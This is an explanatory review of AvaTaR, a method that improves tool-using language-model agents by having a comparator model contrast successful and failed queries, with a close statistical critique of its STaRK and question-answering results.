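# AvaTaR: improving a tool-using AI agent by comparing its successes and failures

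## The problem AvaTaR addresses, and how success is measured

AvaTaR (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is a method for improving an AI agent without retraining the model inside it. An agent here means a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, which are functions such as a web search, a database lookup, or a program that scores how similar two pieces of text are. How well the agent uses its tools depends heavily on its prompt, the instructions that describe the task and the tools before work begins. People usually write prompts by hand. AvaTaR gives much of that job to a second language model, which compares requests the agent handled well with requests it handled badly and writes new instructions based on the differences.

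AvaTaR comes from Stanford's computer science department and Amazon. Its ten authors posted a preprint in June 2024 and published the paper that December at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Shirley Wu, the first author, was a doctoral student at the time. Her two advisers, Jure Leskovec and James Zou, share senior authorship equally. The same ten people had built STaRK, the search benchmark that supplies three of AvaTaR's seven test tasks.

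### Why the instructions are hard to write

Wu and colleagues describe what an agent does as an action sequence, [α₁, …, α_L]. Each action is a triple (f, i, o) consisting of a tool f, its input i, and a variable o that holds the output. Later actions can use the outputs of earlier ones, and the last action produces the answer. To write a good sequence, the agent has to split the request into parts, choose a tool for each part, and combine the results.

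A mistake at any of these stages can spoil the answer. Wu's doctoral thesis, *Collaborative AI Agents* (2026), describes a case in which all of them went wrong. A shopper wants swim fins from the brand TUSA, with a split-fin design for better propulsion. The agent first scores every product description for its similarity to the words "swim fins", which leaves out the brand. It then looks for the exact phrase "split fin design for better propulsion", which no description contains, so every product scores zero. When it multiplies the two scores, the whole catalog ties at zero, so the "top five" products it returns are arbitrary.

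Both of these mistakes needed fixing for the search to work. If the agent had only loosened the text match in the second step, it could still have recommended another company's fins. Adding a brand check but keeping the exact-phrase search would still have given every product a score of zero.

This is why writing the instructions by hand takes so much trial and error. For their search tasks, Wu and colleagues gave the agents a library of 28 functions, and the instructions have to guide which functions an agent calls, in what order, and how much weight it gives each result. A combination of tools that works for one type of request may do badly on another, so someone who tunes a long prompt against a handful of examples can make the agent worse on requests they never tried.

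### What earlier agents learned from their mistakes

The AvaTaR paper contrasts its method with several general methods for building agents that existed by 2024. One was ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues presented in 2023. As Wu and colleagues describe it, a ReAct agent alternates between reasoning and acting. It writes a thought, calls a tool, reads the result and continues. It learns nothing from one task that it could use in the next. The swim-fin agent was a ReAct agent, and the AvaTaR paper observes that such agents apply much the same tools to very different queries, guided by the underlying model's existing assumptions about tools.

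Two other methods from 2023 added a form of self-criticism. In Self-Refine, the model gives feedback on its own output and revises it, but keeps no memory afterward. In Reflexion, the agent writes a reflection on how its attempt went and stores it for use in later attempts. ExpeL, published in 2024, extracts insights from both successful and failed action sequences. For a new task, the agent retrieves those insights and adds them to its prompt.

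Wu and colleagues argue that a lesson from a single failure is too narrow, because several things interact in a long action sequence and one failed query may expose only one of them. An agent that reflects on the swim-fin failure might correctly conclude that it should avoid exact-phrase searches, but never notice that it also tends to lose brand names. The lesson can also fit the example too closely. In image searches, the researchers saw Reflexion agents try to "extract the color of a hat" from pictures that had no hats in them. Their remedy is to take a batch of queries, some that went well and some that went badly, and look for what separates the two groups.

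Wu's thesis describes the problem more broadly, as a failure to learn from experience. She cites a flight-booking agent that kept treating one-way requests as round trips even after users had corrected it. She thinks more memory would not solve this, because an agent can have access to its whole history and still not draw a general rule from it, such as "always extract brand constraints explicitly before searching".

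The diagnosis is plausible and the hat example is a good one, but some of the related claims go beyond the evidence. The thesis states that Reflexion agents fail to improve when they meet similar queries again. The benchmark tables give only one score per method, so they cannot show whether an agent improved over successive attempts. They also provide some evidence that reflection helps, since on STaRK's academic papers, Reflexion put a correct paper first for about 41% of queries, compared with about 31% for ReAct.

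ExpeL is the earlier method most similar to AvaTaR, since it already learned from successes as well as failures. However, Wu and colleagues leave it out of their table of the features that set AvaTaR apart from ReAct, Self-Refine and Reflexion. AvaTaR's addition to ExpeL's approach is narrow. It contrasts groups of queries under the same action sequence and uses the comparison to write instructions for using tools across the whole sequence.

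### STaRK: searches that mix text and relations

Testing whether new instructions help requires many queries with known answers, hard enough that the choice of tools matters. *STARK* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) provides such a collection, built around three knowledge bases. Each knowledge base is a graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of entities, such as products or papers, and E is the set of relations between them, such as "has brand" or "cites". Each entity i has a set of text documents Dᵢ. Given a query, the system must return the entities that meet the query's relational conditions in G and whose documents meet its textual conditions.

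| Knowledge base | What it holds | Entities | Relations | Synthetic queries | Average correct answers per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Products, brands, colors and categories, with reviews and customer questions | 1,035,542 | 9,443,802 | 9,100 | 17.99 |
| MAG | Papers, authors, institutions and fields of study, with titles and abstracts | 1,872,968 | 39,802,116 | 13,323 | 2.78 |
| Prime | Diseases, drugs, genes, pathways and six other biomedical types | 129,375 | 8,100,498 | 11,204 | 2.56 |

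One of the MAG queries is "Search publications by Hao-Sheng Zeng on non-Markovian dynamics." Authorship is a relation in the graph, but the topic has to be found in the text of the papers.

Searching by text similarity alone tends to fail on such requests. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the query asks for physics papers from a particular French engineering school on nonlinear models of piezoelectric elements. A standard similarity search gave high scores to papers from other institutions because the works they cited had the right keywords in their titles. The search could not check whether a paper came from the school.

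Nobody could write more than 33,000 queries by hand and then find every correct answer among a million products, so the team generated most of them with language models. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick a relational condition from a list of templates and fill it in. "Belongs to a brand" becomes "belongs to Radio Flyer", and every Radio Flyer product is now a candidate answer.
2. Choose one candidate at random as the seed answer and have a language model pull properties out of its text. For one tricycle these were that a child can push it along (from the description) and that it is fun and safe (from a parent's review).
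3. Have one model turn the condition and the properties into a natural request, in the voice of a customer, researcher or doctor. A second model then rephrases it and adds context.
4. Have several models check the other candidates against the textual properties. A candidate joins the list of correct answers only if all of them accept it.

The last step, a filter, decides which answers count as correct, so its errors affect every score on the benchmark. Wu and colleagues tested it by measuring how often it accepted the seed answer, which it should always accept. The rates were 86.6% on Amazon, 98.9% on MAG and 92.3% on Prime, so the filter wrongly rejected about 13% of the seed answers on Amazon. If it also rejects other correct products, a search system sometimes loses credit for a correct result. Wu and colleagues present these figures as a check on precision, but the figures don't measure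 how often the filter accepts wrong answers.

The team also asked 63 people to rate a sample of the queries. On average, 94.1% rated them neutral or better for naturalness, and 78.7% rated them positively.

Besides the synthetic queries, the team reserved a small set of human-written queries for testing. Wu and colleagues put its size at 274 in their introduction, although their counts for the separate knowledge bases (81 for Amazon, 84 for MAG and 98 for Prime) add up to 263. Thirty-one volunteers each received randomly chosen entities, read the attached text, explored the connections and wrote queries that each entity would satisfy, without naming it. The team then checked the answers by hand. The volunteers' wording is livelier than the models'. For example, one volunteer, describing a bone disease, asked for the name of "this sneaky bone-killing culprit". These queries help test whether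 an agent's instructions still work on phrasing unlike that of the training queries. They still differ somewhat from real searches, because the volunteers started with the answer in front of them.

### Four ways to score a ranked list

A search system returns a ranked list, and STaRK scores the list in four ways. Suppose a query has five correct answers and the system's top 20 results include two of them, at ranks 2 and 15.

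**Hit@1** is 1 if the top result is correct and 0 otherwise. Here the first result is wrong, so the score is 0.

**Hit@5** is 1 if at least one of the top five results is correct. The result at rank 2 is correct, so the score is 1.

**Recall@20** is the share of all correct answers that appear in the top 20. The system found two of the five correct answers, which gives 2/5 = 0.4.

**Reciprocal rank** is 1 divided by the rank of the first correct answer, in this case 1/2 = 0.5. The mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, is the average over all queries:

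MRR = (1/|Q|) × Σ 1/rank(q)

where Q is the set of test queries and rank(q) is the position of the first correct answer to query q. If a second query had a correct answer in first place, its reciprocal rank would be 1 and the MRR over the two queries would be 0.75. The other measures also become averages over the test set, so a Hit@1 of 40% means that the top result was correct for 40% of the queries.

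These metrics can change independently. If the system moved the first correct answer from rank 2 to rank 1, Hit@1 would rise from 0 to 1 and the reciprocal rank from 0.5 to 1, while Recall@20 would stay at 0.4. If it moved the other correct answer from rank 15 to rank 3, none of the four metrics would change, though a person reading the list would surely notice. Hit@1 suits a shopper who takes the first suggestion, while Recall@20 is better for a researcher who needs every drug that interacts with some gene.

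Wu and colleagues say they chose the cutoff of 20 for Recall@20 because no query has more than 20 correct answers, but they also report that about 22% of the Amazon queries have more than 30. A query with 40 correct answers cannot score above 50%, because only 20 of them fit in the top 20. An Amazon recall of 60% is therefore closer to the best possible result than it looks.

The four measures apply only where the output is a ranked list. Wu and colleagues also test AvaTaR on three question sets that call for written answers. They count answers that exactly match the reference for HotpotQA, and have a language model judge the answers for ArxivQA and ToolQA.

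## Running the optimization step by step

To run AvaTaR, a user needs training queries with known answers, a metric that scores the agent's output, and a written description of each tool. The training set can be small. For the question-answering tasks, Wu and colleagues used 100 questions each from HotpotQA and ArxivQA, and 40 from ToolQA.

Two language models then take turns. The actor writes the tool calls, and the comparator analyzes the results and writes instructions for the actor. In the retrieval tasks, the actor writes its action sequence as a Python program that accepts any query, so the same program can run on many training queries.

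### One round of the loop

For retrieval, a round goes as follows:

1. The actor writes a program. Its prompt contains the structure of the knowledge base, the tool descriptions and some example queries. It asks for a function that takes a query and a list of candidate entities, and returns a score for each candidate.
2. The system runs the program on a sample of training queries and scores the results with the metric.
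3. The system sorts the queries using two thresholds, ℓ and h, where 0 < h ≤ ℓ < 1. A query that scores above ℓ is positive, and one that scores below h is negative. Queries in between drop out.
4. The system draws a random batch of b queries, half of them positive and half negative.
5. The comparator reads the program and the batch, and writes general advice.
6. The actor receives this advice along with its original prompt and its previous program, and writes a new program.

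Wu and colleagues set ℓ = h = 0.5 and b = 20 for every dataset, so each batch has ten positive and ten negative queries. They run the loop for a fixed number of rounds and keep the program with the highest score.

Two checks run alongside the loop. A validity check catches faults such as incorrect function calls, and a timeout raises an error when a program takes too long. Either one prompts the actor to fix the problem, for example by removing redundant operations.

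A memory bank carries programs from one round to the next, along with the comparator's instructions and each program's score on a small set of training queries. It keeps only the five highest-scoring programs to limit the length of the actor's prompt. Because the query sets are small, a program that scored well by luck can stay ranked above a better one.

Wu and colleagues illustrate a round with shopping queries from Amazon. The program at that point extracted only a brand name from each query and compared it with product documents by embedding similarity, which measures how close two texts are in meaning. This worked well when the product features were straightforward, but badly when the description was detailed, the brand was less obvious, or the shopper mentioned a related product, as in a request for bracelets to match a set of football wristbands. The comparator advised extracting more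 attributes and matching brands more precisely. The actor's next program extracted the product type, features and related products as well as the brand. It also replaced the similarity score for brands with a tool that uses a language model to check whether a product meets the requirement.

### What the comparator sees

The comparator's prompt contains the actor's original prompt, the current program, and two lists of queries with their scores. The comparator must contrast the queries that went well with those that went badly, check the program's logic for inconsistencies, and propose a change that would help the queries that went badly. The instructions call for high-level patterns to discourage fixes that suit only one query.

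AvaTaR compares runs of the same program on different queries, so the comparison can suggest which kinds of query the program handles badly. The comparator then has to work out a better approach for itself, whereas comparing a good and a bad attempt at the same query can suggest which behavior works better.

The scores also don't always show why a query failed. The prompt leaves out the products that the program returned and the correct answers, so if a query scores zero, the comparator cannot tell whether the program ranked the right product too low or never had it among the candidates. Some negative queries may also be too vague for any program to answer well, and the comparator could mistake that vagueness for a flaw in the code.

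Question answering differs because the actor writes a new action sequence for each question, so there is no single program to show the comparator. Wu and colleagues give one comparator template for all tasks, with a slot for "previous actions", but do not explain how they fill it for question answering. Anyone using the question-answering version should print a full comparator prompt to check that it lists the tools used for each question, because without them the comparator's advice about tool use is much less useful.

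### The swim-fin query with numbers

The shopper's request for TUSA swim fins with a split-fin design shows what the loop can change. The ReAct agent failed because it multiplied two scores, one of which was always zero. Wu's thesis sets out how an optimized program handles the same request:

1. It splits the query into a brand ("TUSA"), a type ("swim fins"), a material (none given) and features ("split fin design for better propulsion").
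2. It scores entities by how similar their type is to "swim fins" and keeps the top 20.
3. It compares the brand of each remaining product with "TUSA" by counting shared words.
4. It asks a language model how well each product's documents satisfy the requested features.
5. It adds the type, brand and feature scores with weights of 0.43, 0.37 and 0.20, and returns the five products with the highest totals.

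The scores in this table are invented to show the arithmetic:

| Product | Type | Brand | Features | Optimized total | ReAct total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUSA split fin | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.917 | 0.90 × 0 = 0 |
| Another company's split fin | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.630 | 1.00 × 0 = 0 |

The TUSA total is 0.43 × 0.90 + 0.37 × 1.00 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.387 + 0.370 + 0.160 = 0.917. The other product has perfect scores for type and features but ranks lower because it scores 0 for brand.

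With a weighted sum, one bad score no longer brings the total close to zero, as it can with a product. But the sum can penalize a bad score too little. The other company's split fin still scores 0.630, so it could appear in the top five even though the shopper named a brand. A TUSA fin with an ordinary blade would score 0.757 if its type and brand scores were the same and its feature score were zero. It would rank above the other company's split fin, which is the wrong order for a shopper who cares more about the design than the brand.

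The weights probably come from the language model's own revisions, although the thesis calls them "optimized parameters". The actor's prompt requires it to declare any weights, with default values, in a dictionary called `parameter_dict`, and the comparator sometimes advises changing them. Wu and colleagues describe no numerical search for the best values, so the difference between 0.43 and 0.45 may mean little. Because the weights are stored in a dictionary, a user could easily add such a search after the loop finishes.

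### Candidates and query groups

The optimized program can only rank the products it receives. In the swim-fin example, if the catalog holds more than 20 products of the right type, the filter in step 2 could discard every TUSA fin before the program checks any brands.

A similar limit applies to the whole STaRK setup. The actor's prompt gives the program a subset of the knowledge base as a list of candidates, with an adjustable length. Wu and colleagues write in their code's README that the download includes embedding search results, which are probably the source of these candidates. If a query has five correct answers and only three are on the list, Recall@20 cannot exceed 3/5 = 0.6, however well the program ranks the candidates.

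The scores on STaRK's human-written queries suggest that this limit matters. On MAG, the collection of academic papers, Recall@20 is 35.95% for embedding search with OpenAI's ada-002 model, ReAct and Reflexion, and 35.94% for AvaTaR. Scores would be this close if all four methods were reordering the same 20 papers. On Prime, the biomedical collection, AvaTaR reaches 53.34% against 41.09% for ada-002, so it must have had access there to more than ada-002's top 20. Before running any optimization, a user should measure how many correct answers the candidate list contains.

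The README also shows that the STaRK script optimizes a program for one group of queries at a time. The user names a dataset and a group, and the download includes files that assign queries to groups. The README gives no rule for these assignments, so anyone with new data has to invent one or put all queries in a single group. With several groups, the deployed system also needs a way to send each new query to the right program.

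### Choosing the thresholds and the batch size

Wu and colleagues tested nine combinations of thresholds on the Amazon data. The table shows Hit@1 in percent:

| | h = 0.3 | h = 0.4 | h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ = 0.5 | 48.32 | 50.01 | 49.87 |
| ℓ = 0.6 | 47.89 | 49.56 | 50.45 |
| ℓ = 0.7 | 47.75 | 48.56 | 49.34 |

Hit@1 stays between 47.75 and 50.45, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. The lower threshold, h, seems to matter more. Averaged over the three values of ℓ, Hit@1 falls from 49.9 to 48.0 as h drops from 0.5 to 0.3, while raising ℓ from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers Hit@1 by less than one point. Wu and colleagues suggest that a wide gap between the thresholds lowers performance because it excludes the queries inside it. If so, the moderate failures are useful, since a low h excludes them.

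The best setting, ℓ = 0.6 and h = 0.5, beats the default by 0.58 points. The table has one result per setting and covers only one dataset, so a difference that small could be chance, and the default is a reasonable place to start.

The choice of metric matters more than the exact thresholds. Exact-match scoring gives each answer 0 or 1, so any thresholds between 0 and 1 produce the same two groups. Recall@20 counts only the top 20 results, so a query with more than 40 correct answers scores below 0.5 even if all 20 results are correct. The default settings label such a query negative, and the comparator then looks for a fault that does not exist. These queries are better removed or scored differently.

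Wu and colleagues report only one batch size, b = 20. A larger batch gives the comparator more evidence but makes its prompt longer, and they offer no data on which size best balances the two.

### Deploying a program or a set of instructions

After the last round, a user can deploy either the best program or the best instructions. Wu and colleagues deploy the program for retrieval, so the actor is no longer needed and every new query runs through the same code. Engineers can read and test that code. It also costs less to run because no model has to plan each search, although some tools still call a language model. But the program cannot change its approach for an unusual request.

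For question answering, AvaTaR keeps the instructions, and the actor writes a new action sequence for each question. This suits questions that have little in common, but the actor has to plan every time, and it may handle the same question differently from one run to the next.

### How far the gradient analogy goes

Wu and colleagues compare the batch of queries to a batch of examples in neural-network training. A network has numerical weights θ, and a loss Lᵢ(θ) measures its error on example i. Training estimates the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, by averaging over b examples:

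g = (1/b) × Σ ∇Lᵢ(θ)

Mini-batch gradient descent averages the gradient of the loss over b examples to get an estimate, g, then moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. A gradient from one example is noisy, but if the examples are a random sample, the variance of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/b. AvaTaR uses the comparator's advice in place of g.

By this analogy, a group of failures is more useful than a single one. If only one of ten failed image searches involves a hat, the comparator has good reason to look for a broader problem.

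The mathematics of gradient descent does not apply here, however. A small enough step against the true gradient lowers a network's error, but rewriting a program carries no such guarantee and may fix the negative queries while breaking the positive ones. The comparator also does not average anything, so one striking query can dominate its advice. The batch is half positive and half negative whatever the real proportions, so it is not a random sample of the training data.

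Ten negative queries can also show patterns that arise by chance. Suppose that half of all queries mention a color, and color has no effect on the score. The chance that at least eight of the ten negative queries mention a color is 56/1024, or about 5%. If the comparator considers 20 independent features like this one, the chance that at least one of them shows such a pattern is about two in three. Comparing the negative queries with the positive ones will reveal some of these coincidences, but not all.

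According to the thesis, the method has no formal guarantee of convergence. The safeguard in practice is to score each new program and keep the best one, so a program based on bad advice wastes a round but need not reach users.

### How a run can go wrong

Too few positive or negative queries can stall the loop. If the first program succeeds on 5% of queries, the system has to score about 200 of them to find ten positives. Near the end of a successful run, failures become rare instead, and Wu and colleagues suggest adjusting the lower threshold to keep enough negatives. Signs of either shortage are batches that keep repeating the same few queries or contain far fewer than b/2 positives or negatives.

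Slow programs time out, usually because they use tools that call a language model for each candidate. A program that makes one such call for each of 20 candidates, on 20 queries, needs 400 calls for a single evaluation, or 10,000 over 25 rounds. In the thesis, a separate system that used GPT-4 to rescore 20 candidates took about 25 seconds per query on average. The actor's prompt includes an instruction to eliminate unsuitable candidates early, which reduces the number of calls. If the time limit is too strict, though, the actor may drop accurate tools along with wasteful ones, which would eliminate the timeouts but lower the scores.

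Long prompts are a related problem. The actor's prompt may include the tool descriptions, the example queries, the latest advice and up to five earlier programs. Wu and colleagues designed AvaTaR for models that accept up to 128,000 tokens (word fragments), and they warn that delays and costs could become a serious obstacle with hundreds of tools. A user would see the cost per round rise, and might find that the actor fails to use some of the tools described in its prompt.

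Wu and colleagues also expect weaker performance on queries that need unfamiliar combinations of tools. This is easy to miss with a fixed program, because the program still returns a ranked list and raises no error. The sign is lower scores on recent real queries than on the validation queries, mostly for new kinds of request. Wu and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring, which requires someone to keep labeling a sample of real queries with correct answers.

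### The code and the DSPy version

The README offers two ways to use AvaTaR. One is a set of scripts for reproducing the STaRK and image-search experiments. The other, for general question answering, runs in DSPy, an open-source Python framework for building and optimizing programs that use language models. Herumb Shandilya added AvaTaR to it in July 2024. A minimal version looks like this:

```python
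from dspy.predict.avatar import Avatar
from dspy.teleprompt import AvatarOptimizer

def exact_match(example, prediction, trace=None):
    return float(prediction.answer == example.answer)

# search_tool and questions are defined elsewhere
agent = Avatar(signature="question->answer", tools=[search_tool])
optimizer = AvatarOptimizer(
    metric=exact_match,
    max_positive_inputs=10,
    max_negative_inputs=10,
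    max_iters=10,
)
improved = optimizer.compile(student=agent, trainset=questions)
```

`Avatar` is the actor, and `AvatarOptimizer` runs the comparator. The metric is an ordinary function that returns a score. The two input limits cap how many positive and negative examples the comparator receives, so setting each to ten matches the paper's batch of 20. `max_iters` sets the number of rounds.

This code may no longer run. In March 2026, DSPy's optimizer guide did not list `AvatarOptimizer`, and neither did the API reference menu on DSPy's *Tools* page in June. A copy of the README on Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of open-source projects, links to an example notebook in a folder named "outdated_v2.4_examples". DSPy's own tutorial on advanced tool use uses a different optimizer, SIMBA. The class may still be in the package without appearing in the documentation, and trying the two import lines above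 in the installed release will show whether it is.

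## What the experiments show, and how far the numbers can be trusted

Wu and colleagues used 2024 language models in their experiments: Claude 3 Opus for the search tasks, GPT-4 for HotpotQA, and GPT-4o for ArxivQA and ToolQA. Much stronger models have since replaced them all, so the scores are a poor guide to what an agent could achieve today. They are more useful for comparing AvaTaR with competing methods from the same period.

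The HotpotQA comparison adds one rival method, *Retroformer* (Yao, Heinecke and colleagues, 2023), which trains a small language model to write feedback on an agent's failed attempts. ToolQA supplies four test sets. SciREX has questions about machine-learning papers and Agenda has questions about personal calendars, and each comes in an easy and a hard version.

The table gives Hit@1 for the four search tasks and the share of correct answers for the rest, all in percent.

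| Test set | AvaTaR | Best listed baseline | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaRK Amazon | 49.87 | 42.79 (Reflexion) | 7.1 | 16.5% |
| STaRK MAG | 44.36 | 40.71 (Reflexion) | 3.7 | 9.0% |
| STaRK Prime | 18.44 | 15.28 (ReAct) | 3.2 | 20.7% |
| Flickr30K Entities | 42.4 | 38.8 (ReAct) | 3.6 | 9.3% |
| HotpotQA | 53.0 | 51.0 (Retroformer) | 2.0 | 3.9% |
| ArxivQA | 84.0 | 77.0 (Reflexion) | 7.0 | 9.1% |
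| SciREX, easy | 37.5 | 36.7 (ExpeL) | 0.8 | 2.2% |
| SciREX, hard | 23.3 | 17.5 (ReAct) | 5.8 | 33.1% |
| Agenda, easy | 60.0 | 56.6 (ExpeL) | 3.4 | 6.0% |
| Agenda, hard | 4.17 | 3.33 (ReAct, Reflexion) | 0.8 | 25.2% |

AvaTaR comes first in every row. It also leads on the other search metrics, except for Recall@20 on MAG, where it scores 50.63% and an embedding search that splits documents into chunks scores 50.80%. So on MAG, AvaTaR ranked correct papers higher but didn't find more of them. This is a little surprising, because the optimization loop used Recall@20 to identify which queries had gone well. The limited candidate list may explain this.

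In the Flickr30K Entities task, the agent searches about 30,000 pictures for the one that matches a given caption. It can't see the captions of the pictures it searches, but it can see the pictures and short phrases that describe parts of them. AvaTaR's final program compares the query with those phrases and with visual details that a language model extracts. It also gives rare words more weight, so "pierced" counts for much more than "man". The tool library had no function for this weighting, so the actor built one from existing tools.

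### Rebuilding the headline averages

In their abstract, Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 14% in Hit@1. A relative gain divides the improvement by the old score, so a rise from 40% to 44% is a gain of 10%. The 14% is the average of the four gains they print for the search tasks:

(16.6 + 9.6 + 20.7 + 9.2) / 4 = 14.0

The 9.6% for MAG is an error. The correct figure, calculated from the scores, is 9.0%, which matches Wu's thesis. Correcting it barely changes the average. In percentage points, the average gain is 4.4.

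For question answering, the thesis gives an average gain of 13%, which comes from six results:

(3.92 + 9.09 + 2.18 + 33.1 + 5.82 + 25.0) / 6 = 13.2

The two hard ToolQA sets contribute almost three quarters of that total, and the median gain is only 7.5%. Agenda-hard provides the weakest evidence of the six. Wu reports 60 test queries for ToolQA, so a score of 3.33% is two correct answers and 4.17% is two and a half. The half may mean that the score is an average over two runs, or that the set was larger than stated. On 60 questions, the difference is half a correct answer, yet it counts as a 25% gain. If Agenda-hard had ended in a tie, the average gain would have been 9%.

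### Sampling error

A different draw of test questions would have given different scores. If an agent answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

AvaTaR's score of 53 out of 100 on HotpotQA has a standard error of √(0.53 × 0.47/100) = 0.050, or five percentage points. Its 95% interval runs from about 43% to 63%, which includes Retroformer's 51% and Reflexion's 46%. AvaTaR leads Retroformer by two points, but the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about seven points if the methods were tested on different questions.

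The conditions also differed. Yao and colleagues measured Retroformer's 51% on 100 questions of their own, and their agent could try again after a failed first attempt. The retry helps Retroformer, since AvaTaR's agent gets no signal that its answer was wrong. With four retries, Retroformer reached 54%, above AvaTaR's score.

Wu and colleagues may have taken the other HotpotQA baselines from earlier work too. The scores for ReAct and Reflexion, 40% and 46%, are identical to those Yao and colleagues published. If they were taken from there, those agents had only a simple Wikipedia lookup, whereas AvaTaR's question-answering tools include a general web search. Some of AvaTaR's lead could then come from better tools.

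The remaining question sets are just as small. On ArxivQA, AvaTaR leads by seven questions out of 100, with a standard error of between five and six questions. On the four ToolQA sets, if each has 60 questions, it leads by 0.5, 3.5, 2 and 0.5 questions. None of these results is convincing alone, but leading on all six sets is some evidence that AvaTaR is better. If AvaTaR and its best rival were equally good, so that each set was a coin toss, AvaTaR would win all six about once in 64 times.

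The STaRK results are much firmer. The test sets contain about 1,640 queries for Amazon, 2,660 for MAG and 2,800 for Prime, based on the splits that Wu and colleagues describe in the STaRK paper. AvaTaR's leads on these sets are 4.1, 2.7 and 3.2 times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to come from a lucky choice of queries. The Flickr result is less certain. Fourteen of its 15 published scores for Hit@1, Hit@5 and Recall@20 are multiples of 0.4%, which suggests about 250 test queries. A lead of 3.6 points would then be nine queries, a difference that chance could produce.

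These calculations leave out the variation between optimization runs. AvaTaR draws its batches at random, and the language models may write different advice each time, so a second run could end with a better or worse program. Wu and colleagues publish one score per method, without error bars. They answered "NA" to the NeurIPS checklist question about error bars, although that answer is meant for papers without experiments.

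AvaTaR comes closest to repeating a run in its threshold test on Amazon. If each of the nine settings had its own optimization run, the results are reassuring, because even the lowest score beats every baseline in the main table. The paper has no similar test for the other datasets.

### Stronger baselines

A relative gain also depends on which competing methods the researchers include. The main STaRK table leaves out the language-model reranker, which is simple and strong. This method runs an ordinary embedding search, has a language model score each of the top 20 results from 0 to 1, and sorts them by score. It uses no training queries and does no planning.

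The reranker does appear in the appendix, where Wu and colleagues repeat the STaRK experiments with GPT-4 Turbo and label AvaTaR's row "AIR":

| Hit@1 (%) | Amazon | MAG | Prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 38.83 | 23.50 | 10.83 |
| Reflexion | 41.45 | 33.44 | 14.27 |
| Reranker | 44.79 | 40.90 | 18.28 |
| AvaTaR | 48.82 | 46.08 | 20.10 |
| AvaTaR's gain over the reranker | 9.0% | 12.7% | 10.0% |

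The reranker beats ReAct and Reflexion on all three knowledge bases. AvaTaR still comes first, but its average gain is 10.6%, down from 15.6% in the main table.

The rows in the AvaTaR table do not all cover the same queries. The embedding searches have scores from the full test sets, but Wu and colleagues say in the STaRK paper that they ran the rerankers on a random 10% of the test queries because of the cost. ReAct may also have been tested on smaller samples, since its Hit@1 and Hit@5 on Prime are exactly 13/120 and 37/120.

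A 10% sample is about 164 queries for Amazon, 266 for MAG and 280 for Prime, so the reranker's scores have standard errors of 3.9, 3.0 and 2.3 points. AvaTaR leads on all three datasets, by 4.0, 5.2 and 1.8 points respectively, but each lead is less than twice the corresponding standard error.

The sampled queries were at least about as difficult as the full test set. The reranker only reorders 20 results, which cannot change Recall@20, so its recall should equal that of the underlying embedding search on the same queries. On each knowledge base, this recall is within about two points of the embedding search's recall on the full test set.

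The STaRK paper reports baselines that are missing from AvaTaR's tables. On Amazon, BM25, a long-established keyword search method, scores 44.94%, and ColBERTv2, which compares texts word by word using embeddings, scores 46.10%. Both score higher than Reflexion running on Claude 3 Opus, the best baseline in AvaTaR's main table. On Prime, a reranker using Claude 3 Opus scores 17.79%, close to AvaTaR's 18.44%.

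With these baselines included, AvaTaR's gain falls from 16.5% to 8.2% on Amazon and from 20.7% to 3.7% on Prime. The gains on MAG and Flickr stay the same, and the average gain drops from the reported 14% to about 7.5%. On Amazon, the Claude reranker also beats AvaTaR on one measure, placing a correct product in the top five for 71.13% of its sample, compared with 69.16% of queries for AvaTaR. The method still looks useful, but about half of the reported average gain depends on the choice of baselines.

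The only STaRK test of ExpeL, the earlier method closest to AvaTaR, used 50 MAG queries. AvaTaR put a correct paper first for 26 of them, Reflexion for 24 and ExpeL for 20, but AvaTaR's Recall@20 was lower than ExpeL's (53.86% against 55.94%). ExpeL did better on the easy Agenda questions, scoring 56.6% against ReAct's 38.3%. AvaTaR scored 60%, only two questions more than ExpeL, so a method that already learned from successes and failures had achieved most of the improvement over ReAct on that set.

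### What removing the comparator shows

To find out how much the comparator contributes, Wu and colleagues tested AvaTaR-C, a version without it. The validity and timeout checks remain. With Claude 3 Opus, Hit@1 drops sharply:

| Hit@1 (%) | Amazon | MAG | Prime | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 42.14 | 31.07 | 15.28 | 38.8 |
| AvaTaR-C | 40.92 | 33.25 | 8.82 | 28.8 |
| AvaTaR | 49.87 | 44.36 | 18.44 | 42.4 |

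Without the comparator, AvaTaR (called AvaTaR-C) does worse than ReAct on three of the four tasks. This makes sense, since ReAct plans each search separately while AvaTaR-C applies one program to every query. A fixed program seems to be a poor choice until something improves it. AvaTaR-C also scores lower than the full AvaTaR on all six question sets. On HotpotQA, it scores 41% against 53%.

The comparator clearly matters, but the ablation does not show why. AvaTaR's central idea is that a model learns more from comparing successes with failures than from failures alone. Testing this would require a version whose comparator sees the same number of queries, all of them failures, and Wu and colleagues do not report one. Reflexion is a poor substitute because it also differs from AvaTaR in reflecting on one attempt at a time and not producing a shared program.

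AvaTaR may also have had more attempts than AvaTaR-C. Wu and colleagues write in their introduction that 25 rounds raised Recall@20 on Prime from 30.3% to 39.3%. The results table lists the same two scores for AvaTaR-C and AvaTaR, so AvaTaR-C may be the program that AvaTaR starts with. If so, the ablation compares a first attempt with the best of many, and some of the difference could come from the extra attempts. A fairer test would let the actor write 25 programs without advice and keep the best.

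The same passage reports that Hit@1 on Flickr rose from 5.1% to 28.6%, but the results table lists 42.4% for AvaTaR. Wu repeats both figures in her thesis, and neither the paper nor the thesis explains the difference.

### Performance on new queries

By the end of optimization, AvaTaR scored higher on the validation queries than it did on the test queries, so the optimization curve alone overstates its performance. Wu and colleagues, who used the validation queries to track progress, report that performance on them rose from 35% to 75% on Amazon and from 20% to 78% on MAG. On the test queries, AvaTaR's best result on any of the four metrics was 69.16% for Amazon and 59.66% for MAG. The validation queries may have been easier. Choosing the program with the best of many noisy validation scores also tends to favor one that was lucky on those queries.

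The results on transfer to other tasks are more encouraging. Wu and colleagues developed the procedure on Amazon, then used it with the same settings on MAG, Prime and Flickr, where it also improved on the listed baselines.

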